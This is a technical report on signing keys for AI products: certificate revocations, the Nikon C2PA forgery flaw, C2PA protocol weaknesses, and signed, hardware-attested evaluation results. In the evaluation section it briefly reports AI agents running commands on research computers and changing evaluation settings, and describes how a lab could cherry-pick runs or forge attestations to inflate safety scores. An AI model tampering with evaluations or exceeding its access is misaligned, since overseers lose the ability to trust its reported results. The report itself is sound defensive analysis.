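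The notarization block protected users until revocation, because a forged app could no longer be notarized and macOS would stop it unless the user overrode the warning. A thief might have had something notarized before the block, but OpenAI reviewed past notarizations and found nothing unexpected. It also promised to revoke early if it saw any misuse.

OpenAI's 38-day delay seems reasonable, but only because there was no sign of misuse and Apple had to approve every new app. Anyone could have worked out eMudhra's private keys, and browsers blocked them within hours. In DigiCert's case, the malware was already circulating. An AI developer that lost the key for its Content Credentials would be in a worse position than OpenAI was, because nobody has to approve a picture before it spreads. Waiting 38 days would give the thief that long to make forgeries that validators accept.

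### The second round, May to June

The replacement certificate didn't last long. OpenAI announced the TanStack exposure on 13 May, five days after the old certificate was due to be revoked.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 31 March, the malware ran | 11 May, researchers discovered the campaign |
| Public notice | 10 April | 13 May |
| Full revocation | 8 May | 12 June |
| Days from start to notice | 10 | 2 |
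| Days from notice to revocation | 28 | 30 |
| Total days | 38 | 32 |
| Keys affected | macOS | macOS, iOS, Windows and Android |
| Who had to act | Mac users | Mac users |

OpenAI used the same plan again, with the same reason for waiting and the same block on notarization. It told the public much sooner, possibly because it had just been through the procedure. It also replaced every credential in the affected repositories, ended the affected employees' sessions and temporarily restricted the workflows that deploy code.

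Only Mac users had to do anything in either round. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the way the other platforms handle signatures suggests some reasons. Apple re-signs apps that it distributes through its App Store, so an iPhone doesn't depend on the developer's certificate after the download. Windows can still accept older apps if they have timestamps from before the revocation date. On Android, the exposed key may have been the one for uploading apps to Google, which a developer can replace without changing anything on users' phones.

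The two notices could also mislead careful readers, because the version numbers they listed for each app meant different things. In April these were the first versions with the new certificate, so a user who had ChatGPT Desktop 1.2026.051 was safe. In May they were the last versions with the old certificate, so a user who had the listed version, 1.2026.118, still had to update. A company that expects to replace certificates more than once should use the same kind of list each time.

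### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon had to revoke certificates even though no one had stolen a key. On 27 August 2025 it released firmware that let its Z6 III camera attach Content Credentials to photographs. The service was still in beta, and Nikon aimed it mainly at news organisations and other professionals who need to prove where a picture came from.

The photographer Adam Horshack found a way around it within about a week. The camera's multiple exposure mode combines several pictures into one, and one of them can be a raw file already on the memory card. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, Horshack took a picture with a second Z6 III that had no certificate. He then put its memory card into the certified camera and combined that picture with a black frame taken with the lens cap on. The certified camera signed the result as its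 own photograph, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checking site accepted it.

That first picture was a photograph of a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!". Later he wrote software that converts any digital image to Nikon's raw format, and got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The mistake was in the firmware, which did not check whether a picture had come through the camera's own lens before signing it. The private key stayed in the camera and the cryptography worked as designed. As Horshack suggested, Nikon could have refused to sign multiple exposures at all, which would have inconvenienced photographers very little.

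Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, as Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reported the next day. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, the suspension only stopped cameras from getting new certificates. A camera that already had one could go on signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, which then removed the certificate. Someone who wanted to forge pictures would not connect. Nikon also warns in its manual that a camera that stays offline after a revocation still displays its certificate as valid, so an honest photographer might not notice the revocation.

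In mid-September Nikon emailed its registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. The email, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, told users that they could no longer use the credentials on their existing pictures as proof of origin. Timestamps couldn't show which pictures to trust, because the flaw had been there since the first day of the service. Nikon had no way to separate honest photographs from forged ones, so photographers who had done nothing wrong lost their proof. Google's Pixel 10 uses a new key for every photograph, which would allow a narrower revocation if one key were extracted, but not in a case like this one, where the signing software itself was at fault.

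Even then, checking sites went on accepting the forged pug image. The C2PA's software kit could check whether a certificate had been revoked, but the available tools left that check off by default. When Horshack switched it on, his forgeries failed. He asked the developers of c2patool to make the check the default. According to heise online's *Photo news*, Nikon could only switch off its own checking page, which it did for all its cameras. The column speculates that few fake pictures resulted, because hardly anyone used Content Credentials yet.

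### When Nikon revoked the certificates

Sources disagree about when Nikon revoked its C2PA certificates. Nikon wrote in its email that it would revoke them. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* describes the revocation both as promised and as already done. Golaszewski and colleagues date it to November 2025.

Nikon almost certainly revoked the certificate for Horshack's camera in September 2025. The best evidence is Horshack's test, in which his images failed the revocation check by 22 September, when PetaPixel described the result. The November date also conflicts with the rest of Golaszewski and colleagues' account. In their summary, dated 23 April 2026, they report that a validator still accepted the pug "over six months later", which puts the revocation before late October. Nikon may have revoked the other cameras'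 certificates more slowly, and the November date may refer to the end of that process.

### The formal analysis of C2PA

Golaszewski and colleagues published the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols in April 2026 and revised it in June. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and an early version of the conformance programme. They analysed the protocols with CPSA, a program that takes a protocol and what one party has seen, and works out what the other parties could have been doing. If CPSA finds a possible run in which the validator accepts something that the camera never sent, the design is flawed, even if programmers implement it correctly.

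The researchers tested C2PA's design against five goals and concluded that it meets none of them. C2PA itself claims two of the goals, that validators will detect changes to the signed record and to the parts of the file that the signature covers. The researchers added the other three, which are that the camera and the validator should agree on the time of signing, that validators with the same specification and trust lists should agree with each other, and that any change to the file should be detectable.

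The problem is less serious for an ordinary picture than it sounds. The revocation argument, which is enough by itself to show that all five goals fail, applies only to files signed with a stolen or misused key. It is correct for those files, as the Nikon case shows.

The cause is partly the wording of version 2.3, which counts a record as valid if, among other things, the validator has not received an answer that the certificate is revoked. A validator that never checks therefore meets this condition. The researchers write that C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy. The specification allows only the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the validator queries the CA about one certificate. The CA then learns that somebody at a particular internet address is looking at something signed with that certificate. Because each Pixel 10 certificate belongs to a single photograph,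 the CA would also learn which photograph.

Golaszewski and colleagues prefer certificate revocation lists, which C2PA forbids. A validator downloads the whole list and looks up the certificate locally, so the CA learns only that someone fetched the list. They are right that this is better for privacy. Lists can get long and go out of date between downloads, but Firefox already copes with these problems for websites by using compressed revocation data.

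If the check is compulsory, a validator that can't reach the CA has to either accept or reject the picture, a problem browser makers know well. If it accepts, an attacker who can block the connection can get a forgery through, and if it rejects, an outage at one CA makes thousands of genuine news photographs look suspicious. A downloaded revocation list avoids most of this, since yesterday's list is still useful during an outage. Validators could also show a third result, "could not check", or at least stop showing an unchecked certificate the same way as one that passed.

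### Replaceable timestamps

The camera signs the record first, and the timestamp authority then signs a statement about that signature. The camera's signature doesn't cover the timestamp, so someone can replace the timestamp with a newer one, and the validator shows the new date without a warning. C2PA's example of the video with a later timestamp relies on this. Golaszewski and colleagues also found that validators may accept conflicting timestamps on the same file.

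An attacker can make an old signature look newer but can't backdate a new one, so they can't use this method to get a forgery signed with a revoked key accepted. They could, however, give a genuine photograph from March a timestamp from after the revocation, and a strict validator would reject it. A politician might do this to discredit a real picture, though anyone who kept the original file could still prove the earlier date.

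The researchers suggest putting a timestamped statement inside the part of the record that the camera signs, so a later attacker couldn't replace it without breaking the signature.

A date from before a key theft is weaker evidence than the table above assumes if people can change a picture after its timestamp without breaking the signature. In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, Buchanan (2026) showed a picture of a lottery ticket with the winning numbers and a valid timestamp from hours before the draw. The timestamp authority had worked properly, and none of the checking tools Buchanan tried flagged the picture.

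### Validators that contradict each other

About seven months after Horshack's test, Golaszewski and colleagues ran the same pug image through two validators that C2PA lists as conforming. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Verifieddit was right, but neither tool mentioned the revocation that made the signature invalid.

Some disagreement is legitimate, because validators can use different trust lists. Quinn (2025), in a presentation for the news-industry standards body IPTC, described C2PA's plan to freeze its older interim list on 1 January 2026 and keep the certificates on it only to support existing content. A validator that still accepts the old list will grade the same picture differently from one that uses only the new list, even though both are following their own rules. But a reader who gets two results for one picture can't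 tell whether the validators have different policies or one has made a mistake. The researchers attribute much of the inconsistency they found to loose rules and missing information, such as the specification's version number.

### C2PA's response and later versions

C2PA doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the analysis. Its news page had no response as of the end of July 2026. The coalition may have replied in a working group or on a mailing list.

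The researchers say that version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions, which they had evidently shared before publishing. They write that version 2.4, from April, addresses none of their concerns.

No later version seems to have followed 2.4, since Buchanan was still citing it as the specification on 2 October 2026. So revocation checks were very probably still optional that autumn, a year after Nikon's customers lost their credentials.

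A platform can switch on the revocation check in its own validator without waiting for the standard, as Horshack did with one setting. An AI developer that signs images can ask the main checking sites whether they check for revocation. Until they answer, it should assume that revoking its certificate won't stop a forgery.

### Model weights already downloaded

Revocation can do little for model weights that people already have. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains that an issuer can take a revoked certificate off its own site, but web servers and other programs keep local copies, so each program has to check whether the certificate is still good. Revocation is harder for model weights because most users check a signature at most once, when they download the files, and nothing on the computer checks it again.

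macOS can block a revoked app when someone tries to open it. No widely used program for running models does the equivalent. A company could build it, for instance by extending the check that Kliukovkin has proposed for KServe so that it also looks for revocations each time a server loads a model. A server that had been running since before the revocation would keep the old weights in memory until somebody restarted it.

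If a thief copied the key but the published weights are genuine, revocation does honest users more harm than good unless the developer re-signs quickly. Re-signing takes little work. Because the weights and their hashes haven't changed, Tern AI can sign the same list of hashes with its new key and publish a new signature file of a few kilobytes. A user with a 400-gigabyte model doesn't have to download it again. Their tool hashes the files on disk, which takes 200 seconds at two gigabytes a second, and compares the results with the newly signed list. Tern AI should take the hashes from a copy that it kept from training. If it re-signed whatever the model hub currently offers, it might put a valid signature on an altered file.

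In the second situation, people have downloaded altered weights with a valid signature. Besides revoking the key, the developer should publish the hashes of the altered files, because a hash identifies the exact file no matter which key signed it or how the user got it. The hub can delete the files, but this protects only people who haven't downloaded them yet.

The developer then has to reach everyone else. On Hugging Face, users must request access to a gated model, and its owner can see their usernames and email addresses and write to them. If the model is open to download, the developer may have no list of who has it. An AI company that runs its model only on its own servers avoids these problems because it can replace the file itself.

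Neither the revocation nor a list of bad hashes applies to quantized or fine-tuned (further trained) copies, because their hashes differ from the original's. A backdoor in the original may survive in these copies, and the people who made them would have to notice the warning and withdraw their own files. If each copy recorded the hash of the model it came from, users could check whether its source was affected, but judging by Liu and Tsai's survey of quantized models, few copies have a record good enough to rely on.

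## Signing evaluation results and trusting the hardware keys beneath them

Replacing a model's signing key doesn't change its weights, so a safety test that identified the model by its hash still applies to the re-signed release. But the test result needs its own signature, or anyone could change the score or attach it to a different model. An evaluation attestation is a signed record of who ran which test on which model and what the model scored.

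### An example record

Suppose Tern AI wants to show its customers that its model refuses dangerous requests. Heron, a made-up evaluator, gives the model 500 such requests, and it refuses 463 of them. Heron then signs this record, with the hashes cut short here:

| Field | Value | Substitution that it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 8d20c4… | Tern AI presents the result of a more cautious model |
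| Test set | 500 requests, f17b3a… | Someone uses easier requests, or drops the ones the model failed |
| Test code | 62e9d0… | Someone uses a more lenient grading program |
| Settings | One attempt per request, no added safety instructions | Tern AI counts the best of several attempts |
| Score | 463 of 500 | Someone edits the number |
| Date and request number | 4 November 2026, 7731 | Tern AI answers a new request with an old result |
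| Signer | Heron | Tern AI passes off its own test as independent |

The customer picks the request number at random when asking for the test, so an older record can't contain it. Heron's signature covers the whole record, so nobody can move a score from one record to another. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a security chip signed a statement containing the hash of an AI agent's outcome and a fresh random number. When the experimenters substituted a different outcome, the check failed. The agent's record was synthetic, so the experiment tested only the mechanics.

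There doesn't seem to be an agreed format for signed evaluation results. The open-source project in-toto publishes a general format for signed statements about software. Its record for test results has fields for the configuration, an overall result, and the tests that passed, failed or gave warnings. These fields suit software tests, but there is no separate field for a score such as 463 of 500. Sharif proposed signing a model's training data, weights, deployments and outputs, but included no step for evaluation results.

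### Unpublished results

A record can be accurate in every field and still mislead, because Tern AI may choose which records to publish. Suppose the model refuses each request with a probability of 90%, at random. The score on 500 requests then has a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 500) ≈ 1.3 percentage points.

The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or roughly 92%. If Tern AI publishes only that run, customers will see a valid signature on a misleadingly high score.

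Imamura's *Attestable Audit* (2026) points out this weakness and recommends that the people relying on a result specify the test configuration, instead of accepting whatever the developer presents. Heron could also number its runs, so that a gap in the published numbers would reveal a missing run. Numbering wouldn't help if Tern AI had practised on the same questions in private, which is one reason evaluators keep their test sets secret.

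### Developer, evaluator or machine

If Tern AI signs the result itself, the lab becomes answerable for the number, and a regulator who later found that the model behaved differently could hold the lab to it. But the signature doesn't show that the lab ran the test properly, and the lab has an obvious interest in a good score.

An outside evaluator's signature is better evidence if the evaluator tested the right model. Evaluators often reach a commercial model only through the developer's servers, so they can't hash the weights. Heron could record the hash that Tern AI gave it, but it would have to trust that the servers were running the model with that hash.

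Heron could check this if it had the weights, but Tern AI may not want to hand them over. Heron may not want to share its questions either, because Tern AI could train on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed and prototyped a way around this in *Attestable Audits*. Each side encrypts its files so that only a protected area of a processor can open them. The test runs there, and the processor signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The two sides never see each other's files, and the developer's staff can't edit the score, but readers must trust the processor's maker instead of the developer.

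### How a processor proves what it ran

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area where the processor encrypts the memory that a program uses, so the operating system and the computer's administrators shouldn't be able to read or change what the program is doing. In remote attestation, the processor signs a statement about the program and someone elsewhere checks it.

AMD's version protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how it works:

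1. AMD keeps a root key in hardware security modules. It uses this key only to certify an intermediate key for each family of processors.
2. Each chip contains secret values that AMD fused into it during manufacture. The chip derives its own signing key from these values and from the version of its firmware, and AMD's intermediate key certifies the result. Two chips never share a key, and a firmware update gives a chip a new one.
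3. When the virtual machine starts, a security processor on the chip hashes its initial contents one page of memory at a time. Each hash also covers the previous one, so the last hash depends on every page and on their order. This final hash is the measurement.
4. The program inside asks for a report and supplies up to 64 bytes of its own data. The chip signs the measurement, the firmware versions and those 64 bytes.

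An evaluation record is too long for 64 bytes, but its hash fits. The measurement doesn't cover anything loaded after the start, which normally includes the weights and the questions, so the test program has to hash those files itself and put the hashes in the record. A reader can rely on these hashes only after checking that the test program is the right one.

A customer who receives Tern AI's record and the chip's report should therefore:

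- follow the chip's certificate back to AMD's root key, using a copy of the root key obtained beforehand, and check for revocations
- verify the chip's signature on the report
- compare the measurement with the expected one for the published test program
- make sure that the firmware isn't an old version with known flaws and that debugging was switched off
- hash the record and compare it with the 64 bytes in the report

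Unless the measurements are compared, the signature shows only that some program ran on a genuine AMD chip. To work out the expected measurement independently, the customer has to build the test program from source and get a byte-for-byte identical copy. That requires the kind of record-keeping that Liu and Tsai found missing for quantized models.

Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own keys. According to *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's H200 creates an attestation key each time it starts and signs it with a permanent key inside the device. The checking program follows the certificates back to NVIDIA and compares the GPU's measurements with reference values from NVIDIA.

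Asad and colleagues stress that a measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is correct, or that nobody has broken into it since it started. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, some of its AI agents ran commands on the company's research computers and changed evaluation settings. If a system has been tampered with like this, a signature on its results records whatever the system reports. The settings field in Heron's record would reveal such a change only if the test program recorded the settings it actually used and the reader knew what they should have been.

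### What the prototypes ran and how slow they were

Schnabl and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with its weights rounded to four bits, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The benchmarks covered multiple-choice knowledge questions, summaries and responses to toxic prompts. They ran the model in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE that couldn't use a GPU. For comparison, they ran the same model on ordinary processor cores and a more precise version on a GPU.

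| | In the TEE | Same number of cores, no TEE | GPU, no TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word pieces) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the TEE and eight minutes on the GPU. The TEE made generation only 10% slower, and most of the delay came from running without a GPU. The TEE roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented machine. "Attestable Audits" gives its overall cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but by its own figures this is the ratio for ordinary cores, and the ratio with the TEE is about 48.

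The small accuracy gap between the first two columns comes from random sampling. The 7.5-point gap between the TEE and the GPU comes partly from the rounding, which changes the model being tested. Schnabl and colleagues propose doing the rounding inside a TEE too, so that the processor can sign a statement linking the rounded copy to the original. The statement would show where the copy came from, but not how the original would have scored.

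They expected TEEs with GPUs to cut the cost to perhaps five times normal. Studies of such GPUs have found much smaller speed penalties, though none involved signing evaluation results. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a penalty of less than 10% for a 7-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA's H100. Schambach and colleagues ran a similar-sized model on an H200 and measured a 63% penalty with one request at a time and 35% with 64 at a time. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured 1–3% on the newer B200 with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard settings.

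The way the software sends work to the GPU explains much of the spread. In a TEE, each instruction travels encrypted, which adds at least 12 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid simulated one step of text generation, with about 181 instructions. Sending them one by one made the step take 2.4 times as long as without the TEE, but sending them in one bundle made it only 4% longer. Larger batches also help, because one set of instructions then serves many requests.

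Evaluations may lose more performance than chat services. Asad and Grunseid found higher penalties when the model reads a lot and writes little, as it does in a multiple-choice test. Still, a 40% penalty would hardly matter for a test that takes an afternoon.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company that makes attestation software, and they didn't measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes. They note that NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs, reports similarly low performance penalties. Their main multi-GPU results come from the 229-billion-parameter model MiniMax-M2.7, which lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and 3% on eight.

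This weakens the objection that TEE evaluations are too slow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported in January that evaluators had run such a test on a small language model, and that doing the same for frontier models would require significant efficiency improvements. Speed now looks like a minor problem for models that fit on one machine with eight GPUs, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure models spread over several machines.

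### Attestation keys that researchers recovered

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published two demonstrations that someone with physical access to a server can recover the keys behind remote attestation. The first, WireTap, recovered a key that Intel's SGX system uses to sign reports, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The second, TEE.fail, did the same for newer Intel and AMD systems that protect whole virtual machines. The equipment for each cost less than $1,000.

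Some of the recovered keys came from fully updated machines that still had trusted status, according to the researchers' statement in The Hacker News (2025). The recovered keys also undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the protected virtual machine. An operator could run an AI model without any protection and still pass the reader's check that it was protected, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains.

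For evaluations, this is as serious as the theft of an evaluator's key. If Tern AI had the attestation key of one of its own chips, it could sign a report with the measurement of the genuine test program and a record of 500 refusals out of 500 without running the test. All five of the customer's checks would pass.

Attackers don't always need physical access. Asad and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Shen and Qin used only software to recover the secret from which AMD's older Milan processors derive their signing keys. The attack combined several firmware flaws, and a patch has since closed the initial route. Someone with that secret could forge reports for any firmware version on the affected chip, so requiring recent firmware would not have prevented forgery.

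### What the makers set out to protect against

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail on 28 October 2025. Intel repeated its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access.

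The makers have a point, since AMD had already listed the exclusion in its technical documents. But people who build on TEEs have often assumed broader protection. Schnabl and colleagues said their design keeps out physical attackers because the processor encrypts the memory. Their prototype ran in Amazon's data centres on a system that neither WireTap nor TEE.fail attacked, but they also described the design as compatible with the Intel and AMD systems that TEE.fail later broke.

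Most cloud customers can tolerate the exclusion because they want protection from the cloud company's software and from other customers, and they can usually rely on the company not to tamper with its own servers. But if an evaluation runs on Tern AI's premises, the company that wants a good score also has physical access to the hardware. The chip's signature still helps against honest mistakes, such as testing the wrong version, and against intruders who get in over the network, but it gives little more assurance against a dishonest lab than the lab's own signature.

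Imamura concludes that a neutral third party should host the machines, and suggests cloud companies because they strictly control access to their data centres. The largest AI developers may find it hard to find a neutral cloud company, because Google makes its own models, Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

If a developer extracted a key from its own server, AMD could revoke that chip's certificate, but the developer would have no reason to tell anyone. AMD's reports normally identify the chip, so a customer could accept results only from chips that an independent data centre has listed as its own. This wouldn't work with the alternative AMD key that some cloud companies use, which hides the chip's identity.

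Heron could also sign the record, so that a forger would need both its key and the processor's. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makers' hardware, which lets readers choose which maker to trust. But every extra system gets a copy of the weights and the questions, and a flaw in any one system could leak both.

Hardware attestations can also become invalid through no fault of the evaluator. If a hardware maker revokes a firmware version because of a flaw, attestations made under that version will no longer pass verification, and Imamura's design then requires the developer to repeat the test. That might be impossible if the developer has since deleted the model.

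### Use in practice

Evaluation attestations seem to be at the prototype stage. Schnabl and colleagues produced signed benchmark results for one small model. Imamura's prototype runs a security scanner on Python code, and the paper only sketches how the same method could certify a language model's benchmark score. Evaluators usually publish their findings as reports on their own websites, so readers have to rely on the site's security.

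None of the thefts and leaks at eMudhra, DigiCert, OpenAI and LiteLLM involved an evaluator's signing key, and neither Imamura nor Schnabl and colleagues mention a leak of one. This is little reassurance, because an evaluator that doesn't sign its results has no signing key that could be stolen or leaked.

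## Deciding which safeguards to put first

An evaluator that doesn't sign its results yet can choose its safeguards before it creates a key. Companies that already sign have to decide what to fix first, usually with a small security team. The published incidents are their best guide, although there are only a few.

### Eight safeguards against seven incidents

In the table, "Stopped" means the safeguard would have prevented the main harm if the company had applied it everywhere. "Limited" means fewer people would have suffered, or the company would have had less to replace. A dash means the safeguard would have made no difference. The marks are the author's judgement, and several are open to dispute.

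| Safeguard | OpenAI, March 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 | Nikon | eMudhra | Firmware test keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No default keys | – | – | – | – | – | – | Stopped |
| Tested key generation | – | – | – | – | – | Stopped | – |
| Hardware storage | Limited | Limited | – | – | – | Stopped | – |
| No stored key or token | – | – | Limited | – | – | – | – |
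| Fixed versions and a wait for new packages | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Limited | – | – | – |
| Second approver with a physical device | – | – | – | Limited | – | – | – |
| Scanning with immediate revocation | – | Limited | – | Stopped | – | – | Limited |
| Validators that check revocation | – | – | – | – | Limited | Limited | – |

Forty of the 56 marks are dashes because most safeguards deal with only one way of losing control of a key and the incidents had little in common. Fixed versions and a waiting period rank highest because three of the four attacks on AI companies began when a computer fetched a malicious package or tool.

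None of the safeguards in the table would have stopped Nikon's camera from signing a picture that hadn't come through its lens. Nikon needed a check in the firmware, which key protection can't replace.

### The disputed marks

eMudhra's keys came out of certified hardware modules, so a reader could fairly object that hardware storage did nothing there. The mark assumes that keys stay in the module that generated them, which would have left eMudhra's script nothing to shorten. OpenAI gets only "Limited" because the malware in March could still have altered an app before signing, and the intruder in May might have found the login for a signing service instead of a key. Even so, OpenAI might not have had to replace its Mac certificate twice.

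Keyless signing is marked with dashes for OpenAI because Apple requires a certificate it has issued to the developer, and Android phones expect every update to be signed with the same key. If LiteLLM had used short-lived publishing tokens in March, they would probably have expired before the attackers uploaded their packages, unless the poisoned scanner had obtained a new one, much as the TanStack attacker did two months later.

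The "Limited" rating for fixed versions and waiting in October applies to LiteLLM's users, whom a one-day wait would have protected. LiteLLM's own fixed versions did not protect it.

The second approver's mark for October is based on LiteLLM's normal rule, which the owner's token could have removed. If LiteLLM had enforced approval outside GitHub, the mark would be "Stopped".

Scanning is rated "Stopped" for October only because the safeguard also includes revoking exposed keys. In May, LiteLLM's staff noticed the exposed master key on their own, but nobody revoked it. At OpenAI, the certificates may have been in binary files that a text scanner skips. A scan might have caught the leaked private firmware key early, but replacing it would have required a firmware update for every affected model.

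Revocation checking is marked with dashes for OpenAI because macOS already checks for revocation. In the eMudhra case, such checks would have helped programs such as curl and Python, which kept trusting the weak authorities after the browsers had blocked them.

The table's scores are also too low for safeguards that work, because a prevented theft leaves no incident to count. For example, since June 2023, the keys for new Windows certificates have had to be stored in a hardware module. DigiCert's attackers went after certificates that customers hadn't collected yet, possibly because stored keys had become harder to steal. The table omits Microsoft's loss of its 2016 key. Including it would probably raise the score for hardware storage, but that would be a guess, because nobody knows how the key got out.

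### Costs and staff time

Most signers can store a key cheaply, and keyless signing, fixed versions and a waiting period have no licence fee. GitHub scans public repositories for nothing, but in 2025 its list price for private ones was $19 a month for each person who commits code. A lab with 1,000 such people would pay

1,000 × $19 × 12 = $228,000 a year.

Nobody seems to have published how many staff hours these safeguards take, but the dates of past incidents give a rough idea. LiteLLM pinned its GitHub components to fixed versions within days of the March attack. OpenAI had a new Mac certificate and new builds of four products ten days after the Axios exposure. LiteLLM moved to keyless signing 25 days after the October release, while its engineers were also cleaning up after a break-in. These were all emergencies, and the same work would probably take longer in a quiet month, when it has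 to compete with product deadlines.

### A frontier lab

A frontier lab signs apps, packages, images and sometimes weights, and it has thousands of computers on which someone could install a bad package. A sensible order would be:

1. Fix the versions of outside packages and delay new ones on every machine, including laptops.
2. Move signing keys out of repositories and pipelines into hardware, behind a signing service with its own administrators.
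3. Require two people with physical devices for each release, and for any change to that rule.
4. Scan internal repositories, logs and container images, and revoke whatever turns up before working out how it got there.
5. Practise replacing a key, since OpenAI was much quicker to tell the public the second time.

The signing service matters more in the long run than the waiting period, because a patient attacker can outlast the wait. But moving the keys for four operating systems is a big project, while a lab can set up the waiting period in days. A lab that publishes weights should also record their hashes when training ends, because nobody can reconstruct that record later.

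### A vendor of an image generator

An image generator may sign millions of pictures a day with no one watching, so a human approver can't help and the key has to stay online. The vendor should:

1. Make sure that neither its signing key nor its watermark secret is a published sample. This is probably an afternoon's work.
2. Keep the signing key in a cloud key service.
3. Let the signing service accept only files that come from the generator, and compare the number of signatures with the number of pictures every day.
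4. Timestamp every signature, so that a revocation spares the older pictures.
5. Switch on the revocation check in its own checking page, and ask other checking sites to do the same.

The third job comes from Nikon's experience. A vendor with a perfectly protected key and a careless signing service would have the same problem.

### A small open-source project

A project with two or three volunteers has no budget and probably publishes from GitHub. Its list is short:

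1. Fix package versions and add a waiting period.
2. Revoke any exposed secret the same day, even if someone has already deleted the file.
3. Publish with short-lived tokens and sign without a stored key, in a job that runs nothing else.
4. Have a second maintainer approve each release with a security key, which costs roughly $30.

Maruseac and colleagues show that signing a model takes one command once the signing tool is installed. The project should list the signer's identity and login provider next to the download link, because users need both of them to check the signature.

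A project with one maintainer has no second person to approve signing, and the maintainer's account is in effect the signing key. Hardware security modules and purchased certificates can wait until that account is secure, and the project may never need them.

### An outside evaluator

An evaluator might sign twenty results a year, so a person can look at each one. It should:

1. Start signing a full record of each test, and not just the score.
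2. Keep the key on a small hardware device, away from the computers that run the tests.
3. Have a second member of staff compare the record with the raw results before anyone signs.
4. Publish the public key in several places, including at least one that another organisation controls, so that an intruder on the evaluator's website can't swap it unnoticed.

Keyless signing suits evaluators less well than open-source projects, because an entry in the public log could give clues about an unannounced model. Trusted execution environments come last because they are worth the effort mainly when the developer won't share the weights.

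### Official guidance and legal duties

Official texts have plenty to say about labels and very little about the keys behind them.

| Text | Date | Binding? | Protection of signing keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on Content Credentials from US, Australian, Canadian and British agencies | January 2025 | No | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, marking rule | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | Yes | Not mentioned |
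| EU code of practice on marking AI-generated content | June 2026 | Voluntary | One sentence |
| California AI Transparency Act | In force since 2 August 2026, amended on 30 September 2026 | Yes | Apparently none |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit | May 2024 | No | Model weights only |

The joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners explicitly leaves out the technical details of secure implementation. The agencies advise organisations to preserve metadata, follow the standard's development and keep original media in secure storage, preferably read-only. For networks without an internet connection, they suggest obtaining publishers' certificates in advance. Stored certificates can be used to check signatures, but they don't show whether they have since been revoked.

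The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable way. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Providers don't have to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL puts the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

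Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signatories that attach signed metadata must use their certificates securely and keep the private keys confidential, except where secure handling isn't possible, for example when the system runs on the user's own computer. The code doesn't specify a method, so either a secrets manager or a hardware module might be good enough.

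The exception is realistic, because a program that signs on the user's computer needs a key there. But if every copy contains the same key, that key is a default key, and anyone who extracts it can sign as the provider. A provider should at least use a separate certificate for local copies, so that it can revoke that certificate without invalidating the signatures on pictures from its own servers.

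The code also gives companies more secrets to protect. Users must be able to download signed detection results, so the detector needs a signing key, and a thief could use that key to sign false results. Most content needs an invisible watermark as well as signed metadata. If a company replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise older content, so in practice the company has to keep the old watermark secrets. By 2 February 2027 signatories must also make their detectors work together, and one permitted way is a shared service. Unless that service only forwards queries, it could hold several companies' watermark secrets in one place.

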